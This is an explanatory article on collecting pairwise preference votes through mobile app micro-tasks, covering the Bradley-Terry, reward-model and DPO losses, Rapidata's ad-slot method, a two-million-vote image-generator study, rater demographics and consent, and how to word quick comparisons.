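# Fast Pairwise Preference Collection Through Mobile Micro-Tasks, and What Its Quality Means for RLHF and DPO

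## Pairwise preferences and how models are trained on them

Pairwise preference collection means showing people two of an AI model's outputs for the same prompt and asking which is better. The two outputs form a preference pair, the person answering is a rater, and each answer is a vote. Developers use the votes to rank models and to train them, mostly by one of two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate reward model to predict how highly people would rate an output, then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Both methods need many comparisons, which some platforms now collect by showing users of ordinary mobile apps questions that take a few seconds to answer. Whether such quick votes are good enough depends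 a good deal on how training uses them.

### Why compare instead of score

An image pair might come from the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a yellow wall". One image is bright and sharp, but the bicycle's front wheel has merged with the frame. The other shows an intact bicycle in dull light. Most people can quickly choose between the two. To score each image out of ten, they would have to decide what a seven means, and they would not all decide the same way.

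In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert produced a text pair by asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets about a fish finding joy in a small round bowl. The other wrote something looser, with a line about three seconds of memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and no test could settle which is better. The statistician Ralph Bradley (1982) made the same case for taste tests in *Paired Comparisons*, recommending paired comparison for experiments where "no natural measuring scale is available".

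Experts can agree more closely when they compare items than when they score them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats with the same experts and the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts scored paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them two at a time. The study converted each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which equals 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. For each aesthetic quality, each expert compared 612 pairs but gave only 50 scores, yet comparisons still produced higher agreement when the number of judgments was equalized. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

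Similar evidence exists outside painting. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparisons of captioned images were faster than direct ratings and more consistent between raters. Zhao and colleagues cite *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) as finding that annotators agree more when they see two translations side by side. They also cite work in which the same annotators' ratings and rankings conflicted on a substantial share of items, so the two formats do not simply measure the same quantity with different amounts of noise.

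Comparing is also quicker per answer than rating. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) timed five people, a very small sample, and found that comparing paintings took 10.71 seconds per item, while rating them took 27.28. A full ranking of 50 paintings may take hundreds of comparisons, so comparing does not necessarily save time for someone who wants the ranking. It is more useful to a developer who wants training data, because training uses the pairs directly.

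Pairwise comparisons show which option a rater prefers, but not how good either option is. A rater who picks the dull bicycle may still think it is a bad picture. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is often only the better of the available options, and that both answers may be wrong. A model can still learn from such a pair, but a high win rate against weak opponents does not show that a model's answers are good.

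### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from "A beat B" to a number, developers use a model that Ernst Zermelo published in 1928 for chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to the history in Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each output has a hidden strength $p$, a positive number, and the chance that a rater picks A is A's share of the two strengths:

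$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 75% of the time. Neural networks more naturally produce scores that can be any number, positive or negative, so developers write $p = e^{r}$ and work with the score $r$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the equivalent form:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

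Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores and not on their absolute level.

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. The model, fitted to all 372 comparisons in the test, gives version 2 a strength of 0.519 and version 1 a strength of 0.108, which implies that version 2 would win 83% of the time. Tasters never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but they compared both with versions 1 and 2. The model can therefore estimate strengths of 0.229 for version 3 and 0.143 for version 4, and predict that version 3 would win about 62% of the time. This is why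 a developer can rank dozens of AI models without comparing every pair, provided some chain of comparisons connects them all.

The model assumes that preferences are consistent, in the sense that odds multiply. If people favor A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, they must favor A over C by 6 to 1. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well, and where it failed, one item often had a feature that the others lacked. AI outputs may well be a harder case than products such as pork or typewriter paper. Lambert points out that preferences over them shift with context and framing, can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and combine tone, accuracy, length and taste in a single judgment.

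### The reward-model loss

A developer usually builds a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer outputs one number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights. The output labeled as the winner in the data is $y_w$, and the loser is $y_l$. Lambert sets out the short derivation line by line.

Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of the recorded verdict on one pair is $\sigma(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l))$. If the verdicts are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and the best weights are the ones that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum. Flipping the sign turns the problem into a minimization, and averaging over the dataset $D$ gives the loss:

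$$L_R(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

When the two scores are equal, a pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the winner leads by 2, the contribution drops to 0.13, and if the winner trails by 2, it rises to 2.13. Pairs therefore contribute the most when the reward model scores the loser far above the winner. The formula does not include the number of people who chose the winner.

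*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a loss of this kind to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human choices. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and said which showed the better behavior. They averaged 3 to 5 seconds per pair, so the modern method has used fast comparisons from the start, although those clips were far easier to take in than a page of text.

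In the last stage of RLHF the developer adjusts the original model, written $\pi_\theta$, to earn high reward without straying far from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could produce outputs unlike anything the raters saw, for which the reward model's scores mean little.

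### The DPO loss

This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on it. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(x, y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

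Here $\rho(x, y)$ is the ideal model's probability for the output divided by the reference model's, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. That factor is far too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible output, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

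$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x, y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(x, y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ compares the probability that the model in training gives an output with the probability that the reference model gives it. Its logarithm is positive if training has made the output more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss subtracts the loser's logarithm from the winner's and falls as this difference grows. The difference is multiplied by $\beta$, so when $\beta$ is small, the model has to move far from the reference before the loss gets near zero. The function $\sigma$ converts the scaled difference into a predicted probability that the winner wins, the negative logarithm converts that probability into a penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$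 averages the penalty over all pairs in $D$.

Training starts with the two models identical, so the loss on every pair is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the predicted chance that the winner is preferred rises only to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap between them, both probabilities can fall as long as the loser's falls further, a known weakness that Lambert discusses.

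Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat standard RLHF on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning did slightly better in later comparisons that Lambert reviews, perhaps because DPO usually learns from outputs from earlier or different models. Lambert also considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

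Images are a main use of fast votes, and they need an adapted loss. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, and computing the probability of a finished picture takes a lot of computation. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that Diffusion-DPO avoids this by applying the objective to the whole sequence of steps, so that each preference pair adjusts the noise removal at every stage. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that, on prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, Diffusion-DPO raised the image model SDXL from 0.51 to 0.76 on ImageReward, an automated preference score, while a separate aesthetics score stayed at 5.99. ImageReward is a model of human choices, so the gain is indirect evidence that people would like the pictures more.

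### Votes, labels and two kinds of error

These losses use labels, which the developer makes from people's votes. If ten people compare the two bicycles and seven choose the sound one, the developer combines the ten votes into one label, either "the sound bicycle wins" or a soft label of 0.7, which preserves the share of votes for that bicycle. If a pair has only one vote, the label copies it, including any mistake.

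Taking the majority of more votes reduces the effect of random noise, meaning errors raters make by chance. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of tapping the wrong picture, independently of everyone else. The majority of five votes is then wrong 16% of the time, and the majority of fifteen is wrong 5% of the time. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this kind of error in their reward model by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is.

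Systematic bias is error that many raters share. Suppose a developer asks raters which picture shows a sound bicycle, and 60% pick the wrong one because it is brighter. A single vote is then wrong 60% of the time, the majority of five votes 68% of the time, and the majority of fifteen 79% of the time. With a hundred or so votes, the wrong label is close to certain and will also look very well supported. Lambert lists similar biases in text data, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, strong openings and answers that flatter the user, and warns that they pass easily from the data into the finished model.

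Some disagreement between judges reflects different preferences rather than error. Bradley describes a small 1952 test in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Pork from one of the diets won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other. Pooling the votes gives 8 out of 20, which doesn't reflect either judge's preferences. The split is easy to see with only two judges, but a pooled count from thousands of strangers can hide a similar one.

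### Why collection became the bottleneck

A model can produce a pair of short answers or images in seconds, but managed annotation, in which a developer hires a firm to recruit and instruct raters, takes weeks. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, which start after the two sides have agreed on detailed instructions. For specialties in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to book raters weeks ahead. Developers use the early batches largely for calibration and throw out a larger share of them for poor quality than of later ones. A smaller contract of this kind costs about half a million dollars.

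The delay makes the data less useful as well as setting back the schedule, because preference data works best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Developers hope to see the data improving their model by week four or five. If it isn't, the contract continues, and raters keep comparing outputs from a model that its developers no longer trust.

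## How votes are gathered through mobile apps

Much of the delay in managed annotation comes from finding and instructing raters. Some platforms avoid this by buying advertising slots in mobile apps and filling them with comparisons, so the raters are whoever is using those apps. Most of the public information about the method comes from Rapidata, a Zurich company that sells it as a service.

### One comparison, from request to result

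An example in Rapidata's developer documentation compares two images made from the prompt "A small blue book sitting on a large red book", one by the image generator Midjourney and one by Flux, another generator. The developer uses about a dozen lines of Python to send the two files, the prompt and the question "Which image matches the description better?" The developer can also set how many votes to collect. The default is 10 per pair, and Rapidata recommends 15 to 25 for subjective questions.

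The developer then chooses an audience. The global audience includes everyone the platform can reach, so it answers fastest. A curated audience is made up of people with practice at one kind of task, such as matching images to prompts. For a custom audience, Rapidata recruits people who pass the developer's own gold tasks (questions with known answers), which takes longer. The developer can narrow any of these audiences by country, language, age group, gender or device type, for example to people in the United States or Canada who do not use French.

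Rapidata delivers the comparison through the ordinary advertising market. Its *Privacy Policy* (2022) calls the tasks "creatives", the advertising industry's word for the content of an ad slot. When an ad is due, the app's user can answer a few questions instead of watching it. Jason Corkill, Rapidata's founder and chief executive, told the technology news site VentureBeat that 50% to 60% of users choose the questions. VentureBeat gives the puzzle game Candy Crush and the language-learning app Duolingo as examples of participating apps.

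A user who accepts begins a session. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), a Rapidata study of image generators, reports that sessions had up to three comparisons and lasted 12.5 seconds on average. The question appears in the language of the user's phone, along with a translated prompt if the question needs one. The user taps the better image, continues to the next pair, and returns to the game after the last one.

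Once the pair has enough votes, the developer gets a vote count for each image, a count weighted by the raters' reliability scores, and a record of every vote. In the documentation's example, three people all chose the Flux image. One in Egypt saw the task in Arabic, one in Bangladesh saw it in English, and one in Spain saw it in Spanish. Each record also gives the rater's age bracket, gender and occupation. With these details, a developer can check whether a pooled result hides a split between groups, like the one between Bradley's two pork tasters.

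Collection is fast because thousands of people answer at once. Teikari (2026), in *Rapidata vs. Prolific*, put the same 300 questions to Rapidata's global audience and to Prolific, a platform with a standing panel of paid participants. Rapidata, where Teikari works, collected 15,000 answers from 5,103 people in about two minutes, with a median of three answers per person. At four or five seconds per answer, one person would need 17 to 21 hours to give that many. On Prolific, 150 people gave 3,000 answers. Of these, 95% arrived within ten minutes, and the last arrived after 66 minutes. Teikari timed each platform from its first answer, so these figures leave out setup time, and a custom audience would have added recruiting time.

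### Who pays and who gets paid

Rapidata's website lists prices starting at $4 per 1,000 votes, or 0.4 cents each, and higher prices for tasks with longer context or a narrower audience. The developer pays for the ad slots, and raters get to avoid an ad instead of being paid.

A session of three votes costs the developer 1.2 cents. If it lasts 12.5 seconds, as in the 2024 study, the developer pays about $3.50 per hour of raters' time. On Prolific, Teikari set the reward at the recommended rate of £19.40 per hour, but participants finished sooner than expected and so earned about £25.67 per hour. The total cost per 1,000 answers was $76 on Prolific and $4 on Rapidata. Most of that difference comes from the hourly cost of raters' time, since the two groups answered at fairly similar speeds.

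The saving is smaller per finished label than per vote, because Rapidata's votes were less accurate and each label needed more of them. To get labels that were right at least 99.5% of the time, Teikari needed seven votes per question on Rapidata, at $28 per 1,000 labels, and three on Prolific, at $228 per 1,000. All 300 questions had a correct answer, for example which picture showed the right number of ducks. A developer asking about matters of taste has no known answers to check against when deciding how many votes to buy.

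The price also depends on what advertisers will pay for the same slots. Under Rapidata's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company may pause its service if advertising prices rise unreasonably, and it refunds unfinished work if the pause lasts more than 30 days.

Teikari argues that unpaid raters have less incentive to cheat. This is plausible for organized fraud, since nobody can earn money by answering from many fake accounts. But unpaid raters may still tap at random to get back to their game sooner. Rapidata evidently expects some of this, because in the 2024 study it made people wait five seconds if they answered too fast.

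Other companies use similar methods. Datapoint, also called Datapoint AI, replaces ads inside mobile apps with pairwise comparisons and rankings, and says that app publishers earn more per impression this way. Its announcement gives no figures for volume or accuracy. According to its *Data Labeling* page, Tasq.ai tests large numbers of mobile and gaming users on micro-tasks to find the best annotators.

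Independent evidence comes from *TruEyes* (2022), which tested a system that lets app users label data instead of watching ads. In an experiment with 296 participants, the labels were comparable in quality to those from traditional crowdsourcing, and most users preferred labeling to ordinary ads. This suggests that moving a simple task into an ad slot does not by itself make the answers worse.

### The two-million-vote study

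Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's 2024 study is still useful as a test of the method, though the image models it tested are long out of date. The study used 282 prompts from existing test sets, covering skills such as counting, color and coping with misspellings. Four models (Flux.1, DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion) each made four images per prompt, for a total of 4,512. The researchers paired every image with each of the 12 that the other models made from the same prompt, which gave 96 pairs per prompt and 27,072 overall.

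Raters answered three separate questions about these pairs: which image they preferred, which was more plausible (had fewer odd or impossible-looking things), and which better matched the caption. Each pair received 26 votes per question, for a total of 2.1 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries. Rapidata collected them in "just a few days", according to the researchers.

People saw the prompt only with the caption question. An image could therefore win on preference without matching the prompt, which matters for training on those votes. Caption sessions took about 15 seconds and began with a gold task, so each produced only one usable vote. The other sessions produced up to three votes in 12.5 seconds. Together, the sessions must have taken at least 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

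Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen converted the votes into Bradley-Terry strengths and scaled them to add up to 100, so four equally good models would each score 25:

| Model | Preference | Plausibility | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| Midjourney | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

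Stable Diffusion came last on two questions but second on plausibility. If everyone had simply tapped the nicer picture, the three rankings would have been similar, so at least some raters read the question.

The study's printed formula for calculating these strengths contains a mistake. The researchers cite Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, for the method. Newman writes $w_{ij}$ for the number of times that model $i$ beat model $j$, and looks for the strengths $p$ that make the observed votes most probable. At that point, the slope of the log-probability with respect to each $p_i$ is zero:

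$$\frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{p_j}{p_i+p_j} \;-\; \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}}{p_i+p_j} = 0$$

Moving the second sum to the other side and solving for the $p_i$ in front gives a rule for updating each strength. A computer starts with any positive values and repeats the rule until they stop changing:

$$p_i' = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j/(p_i+p_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(p_i+p_j)}$$

In Newman's rule, the numerator uses the model's wins, $w_{ij}$, and the denominator uses its losses, $w_{ji}$. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen print the losses in both places, so a model's wins have no effect on its strength. Suppose model A beats model B in three votes out of four, and both start with a strength of 1. Newman's rule gives A a strength of (3 × ½) / (1 × ½) = 3 and then leaves B at 1, which correctly implies that A wins 75% of the time. The printed rule gives A a strength of (1 × ½) / (1 × ½) = 1, which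 implies that the models are equally strong.

With four models, the printed rule would replace each strength with a weighted average of the other three, and repeating it would bring them all to 25. The published scores are not all 25, so the researchers almost certainly used the correct formula and made the mistake when writing it up.

### What the votes can settle

On preference, the best model, Flux.1, scored 29.86 and the worst, Stable Diffusion, scored 21.99. These scores predict a modest lead for Flux.1, with 29.86 / (29.86 + 21.99) = 57.6% of the votes between them. About 117,000 votes compared the two on preference (4,512 pairs with 26 votes each). If the votes were independent, the standard error of the win rate would be 0.14 percentage points, so chance could not explain the lead.

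The votes are not fully independent, however, because they all concern the same 282 prompts. If Flux.1's share of the vote typically varies by 15 points from one prompt to another, the choice of prompts alone would give its average a standard error of about 0.9 points. The 57.6% would still be a clear win. But on matching the caption, the scores imply that Flux.1 beat DALL-E 3 by only 50.6% to 49.4%, and that lead could easily disappear with different prompts. Collecting more votes on the same images would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts.

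Each pair has only 26 votes, so the standard error of its vote share is about 10 percentage points. If people in general were evenly divided over two images, a sample of 26 would still split 15 to 11 or more unevenly 56% of the time. This hardly affects the ranking of the models, because errors on individual pairs largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. It matters more to a developer who wants to train on the pairs and must decide whether a 15 to 11 vote makes one image the winner.

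After finishing the study, the researchers discovered that an error had made Stable Diffusion produce bland or senseless images for 19 prompts. They estimate that this affected about 1.5% of the comparisons and consider the effect negligible. But if the error spoiled all four images for each of these prompts, it affected 912 pairs, or 3.4% of the total and 6.7% of those involving Stable Diffusion.

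If, in the worst case, Stable Diffusion lost every vote on those pairs, removing them would raise its share of preference votes against Flux.1 from 42.4% to 45.5%, which is still a loss. Its share against DALL-E 3 and Midjourney would rise from about 48% to 51%. Flux.1 would therefore stay in first place, but Stable Diffusion might no longer be last on preference.

### Comparison with earlier datasets

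Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen describe their study as the largest of its kind "by orders of magnitude", since most earlier evaluations of image generators used 2,000 to 20,000 votes. Datasets built to train reward models were already much closer in size. For *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), users of a web app typed their own prompts, saw two images and chose one. The app collected 968,965 judgments on 66,798 prompts from 6,394 people. Another dataset, HPDv2, contains 798,090 choices on 430,060 pairs, according to *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards* (Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues, 2025).

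The clearest comparison of speed is with *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which took two months to collect 136,892 pairs on 8,878 prompts. Its annotators came from a professional labeling company and followed written criteria. For each prompt, they rated four to nine images on fit to the prompt, realism and harmfulness, then ranked them. Inspectors checked every annotation. Ranking nine images yields up to 36 pairs, so the annotators made far fewer separate judgments than there were pairs, but each judgment took much more work than a tap on a phone.

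Rapidata's study had about twice as many votes as Pick-a-Pic but covered only 282 prompts. Collecting 26 votes on every pair made sense for ranking four models. A wider range of prompts would probably be more useful for training a reward model, which has to score images for prompts it has never seen. At 10 votes per pair, the same 2.1 million votes could have covered about 211,000 pairs, more than Xu and colleagues collected.

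The datasets also differ in who judged the images. Pick-a-Pic users judged images for their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted. Kirstain et al. had friends and colleagues judge some of the same pairs, and these judges scored 68.0% for agreement with the original users, while random guessing scored 56.8%. People who answer a question in place of an ad did not write the prompts either, and more of their votes cannot reveal what the writer had in mind.

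### How much capacity there is

Rapidata's published capacity figures vary widely. The table shows them in votes per minute, alongside the volumes collected in the company's own studies. The rate for the 2024 study is based on reading "a few days" as three.

| Source | Speed | Votes per minute | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | 1.5 million an hour | 25,000 | 15 to 20 million reached |
| Rapidata's website, main text | Over 8,000 a minute | 8,000 | No total |
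| Rapidata's website, questions and answers | Over 300,000 an hour | 5,000 | Over 10 million in one answer, over 32 million in another |
| Teikari's test | 15,000 in two minutes | 7,500 | 5,103 took part |
| Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen | 2.1 million in a few days | About 490 | 144,292 took part |

The highest claimed speed is five times the lowest. The claimed numbers of people may differ partly because they count different things. The website describes the 10 million as users who respond to tasks and the 32 million as people Rapidata has vetted. Neither figure measures how many people are available at a given moment.

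Teikari's test lasted only two minutes, but it is the best evidence for short bursts because Rapidata published the underlying data. For sustained use, the website quotes an unnamed researcher at an image-generation lab that orders over 100 million votes a month, which would average about 2,300 a minute around the clock. A developer planning a long collection would be safer assuming a rate in the low thousands of votes a minute than 25,000.

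### Who the raters are and what they agree to

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen compared their raters' locations with the distribution of the world's population. Africa was overrepresented and Europe slightly so, while Asia and North America were underrepresented. Young people were also overrepresented. Similar numbers of men and women took part, but many raters chose another gender category or did not answer. The platform supplied the locations, and the raters reported their own age and gender.

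The researchers' conclusion that their raters "reflect the world population" is too strong. Roughly matching the population of each continent does not show that the raters were typical of the people who live there. All of them had a mobile device, used an app with ads, and preferred answering questions to watching an ad. According to Corkill, 40% to 50% of users decline the offer, and they might have voted differently. A worldwide mix of raters may also be wrong for a product whose customers live mainly in one country, although the developer can correct for that with a filter.

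Raters in an app agree to less than Pick-a-Pic's users, who signed in with a Google or Discord account and explicitly agreed to share their choices in a public dataset. A game player agrees to answer a few questions in place of an ad, but not necessarily to everything the company does with the data. The burden is small, and players who decline are no worse off.

VentureBeat reports that Rapidata tracks people by anonymous identifiers and does not collect their identities. However, Rapidata's privacy policy also allows it to process users' IP addresses and locations, which the policy acknowledges may be personal data, and to profile users to give them suitable tasks. To justify using this data, the policy cites contracts with clients and legal obligations but does not mention users' consent. According to the policy, which has been in force since 2022, task data does not intentionally include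 personal information such as gender. The 2026 documentation shows that developers receive the voter's gender with each vote, so the policy appears to be out of date.

Some raters seem to be minors. In the documentation's example, the rater in Spain is in the age bracket "0-17", and neither Rapidata's privacy policy nor its terms of service set a minimum age for raters. The terms do restrict what a child might see, because clients may not submit material that could harm raters and need special permission for violence, nudity and other sensitive subjects.

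Developers who want only adult raters can set an age filter before they start, or discard votes from the youngest bracket afterwards. Both options depend on people giving their true age. The youngest bracket also includes both 8-year-olds and 17-year-olds, so developers cannot tell from it whether a rater was old enough to consent without a parent.

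## Writing a comparison that can be answered in seconds

Rapidata allows 25 seconds for all the comparisons in an app session. With three comparisons, that leaves about eight seconds for each, including reading the question and tapping.

The company also limits context, such as the prompt shown with a pair, to 400 characters, or roughly 67 English words. At 240 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed for an adult, a context of that length takes about 17 seconds to read, which is two-thirds of the session. In practice, a context needs to be much shorter than the limit.

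### One quality or overall preference

The developer first has to decide whether to ask about overall preference or a single quality. Take the two bicycle pictures, one bright with a merged wheel and one dull with an intact bicycle. "Which image do you prefer?" lets raters choose by brightness or by how intact the bicycle is, and their votes don't show which they judged by. "Which bicycle looks more real?" favors the intact one. "Which image matches the description better?" barely separates them, because both show a red bicycle against a yellow wall.

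This is common in real data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected judgments on 918,315 image pairs. Three people scored both images in each pair on beauty, detail, fit to the prompt and overall quality. In one of their examples, the more beautiful picture did worse at showing the two boats the prompt asked for.

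Asking one person several questions takes time and may change the answers. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, asked for an overall choice and locked it before showing six narrower questions, so that raters could not revise the choice to fit their later answers. *SAM Audio* (2025) reports that agreement improved when raters scored two audio clips and also stated a preference, but each item took about two minutes instead of one. Neither procedure fits into 25 seconds.

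In an app, it is more practical to put each question to different people, as Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen did. At Rapidata's starting price, 15 votes on one question cost 6 cents per pair, and 15 votes on each of three questions cost 18 cents. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people judged 400 pairs of answers, each with one answer written by an AI and one from a real online platform. They chose which answer seemed more human and which they preferred, and the study measured how often the majority chose different answers to the two questions. A developer can run the same check on a small sample to see whether extra questions are worth paying for. If the majority almost always chooses the same answer, one question is enough.

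Asking annotators how strongly they prefer the winning answer seems less useful for ranking models. Annotators for *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model, could rate an answer "much better" or "slightly better". Using the full scale did not change the ranking of the models, but it did help annotators feel confident in their choices.

### Wording the question

Rapidata advises developers to ask about one thing at a time and to phrase the question positively, for example "Which image looks more realistic?" rather than "Which image looks less AI-generated?" It cites no experiment for this advice, but a rater with eight seconds could easily miss the word "less".

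One of the company's recommended questions breaks both rules: "Which image has more glitches and is more likely to be AI generated?" A glossy portrait with no visible errors can look more artificial than a plain street scene with a bent lamppost, and raters then have to decide which half of the question to answer. The question also has raters pick the worse image, so a developer who forgets to reverse the results before training will teach the model to produce glitches.

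The wording of a question can change people's answers even when their underlying preferences stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short drives in a simple game with points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One drive might earn more points while the other shows better decisions, so there is more than one reasonable way to choose. Changing only the question moved people toward the intended way of choosing, but the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. Training people, or showing them the relevant calculations, worked more reliably, so a well-worded question is a weak substitute for training. Lambert notes that the effects of subtle interface changes are not well studied.

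### What appears with the pair

Rapidata advises showing the prompt only if raters need it, because it adds complexity and cost. Raters can judge which picture looks more realistic without the prompt, but they need it to judge which picture matches the description. For the matching question, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen displayed the prompt word by word and made raters tap "Done" before they could choose an image. This makes the prompt harder to skip, though raters can still tap "Done" without reading it.

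Rapidata can automatically shorten prompts longer than 400 characters, keeping only what seems relevant to the question. This option is off by default. The documentation uses the question "Does the main character wear the right clothing?" The tool could reasonably remove a description of the weather, but it might also remove the sentence that sets the scene in 1890, which determines what the right clothing is. The problem is worse with "Which image matches the description better?", because every detail is relevant and an image gets no credit for matching the details that were removed.

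Developers can run the shortening tool and read its output before they create a job. They should also store the short version with the votes. Otherwise they may train a reward model on the full prompt, with labels from people who never saw all of it.

Translation can change the task too. The app translates the question and the context, but Rapidata's *Translation behaviour* page says it does not translate the texts being compared. A rater in Cairo may therefore see an Arabic question above two English answers. For text comparisons, the developer should restrict the audience to people who read the language of the answers.

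Translating an image prompt can change which image fits it better. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's study included the deliberately misspelled prompt "Tcennis rpacket". DALL-E 3 produced a tennis racket, while Flux.1's image seemed to be based on "packet". A translator has to correct the misspelling or invent a new one, and correcting it to "tennis racket" favors DALL-E 3. Raters in different languages may have judged the same two images against different descriptions.

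The side each image appears on also matters. Suppose two models are equally good, but 10% of raters always tap the left image. If model A is always on the left, it gets 55% of the votes. With random order, both models get 50%. Rapidata randomizes the order by default, and developers should keep that setting except when testing for this bias.

### Forced choice, "both" and "neither"

By default, raters must pick one of the two outputs. In 2012 Mantiuk and two colleagues compared four ways of judging image quality and found that forced choice between pairs took the least time and gave the least variable results. But the other methods were ratings and similarity judgments, so the study did not test forced choice against a paired comparison that also lets raters choose neither output.

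In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) tested the extra "not sure" button directly. They asked paid crowdworkers which of two images had more dots. One image had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and workers had three more seconds to answer. Each worker judged 40 pairs with forced choice and 40 with the button. The researchers counted each "not sure" as half a vote for each image, and kept data from 235 of the 254 participants.

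The button helped a little. Accuracy should rise with the difference in dots, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 with the button and 0.83 without it. Participants also rated the mental demand slightly lower with the button, at 75 out of 100 rather than 77.5, but the overall workload was the same.

People also used the "not sure" button less than they should have. They chose it for only 10% of answers, and for 14% when the images differed by just two dots. When people picked a side on these hardest pairs, they were right 52.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. A "not sure" button therefore removes only a small part of the guessing.

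People also differ in how often they declare ties. Among the experts who compared Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues, the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

Ties may also depend on the prompt. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers to their own questions. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings.

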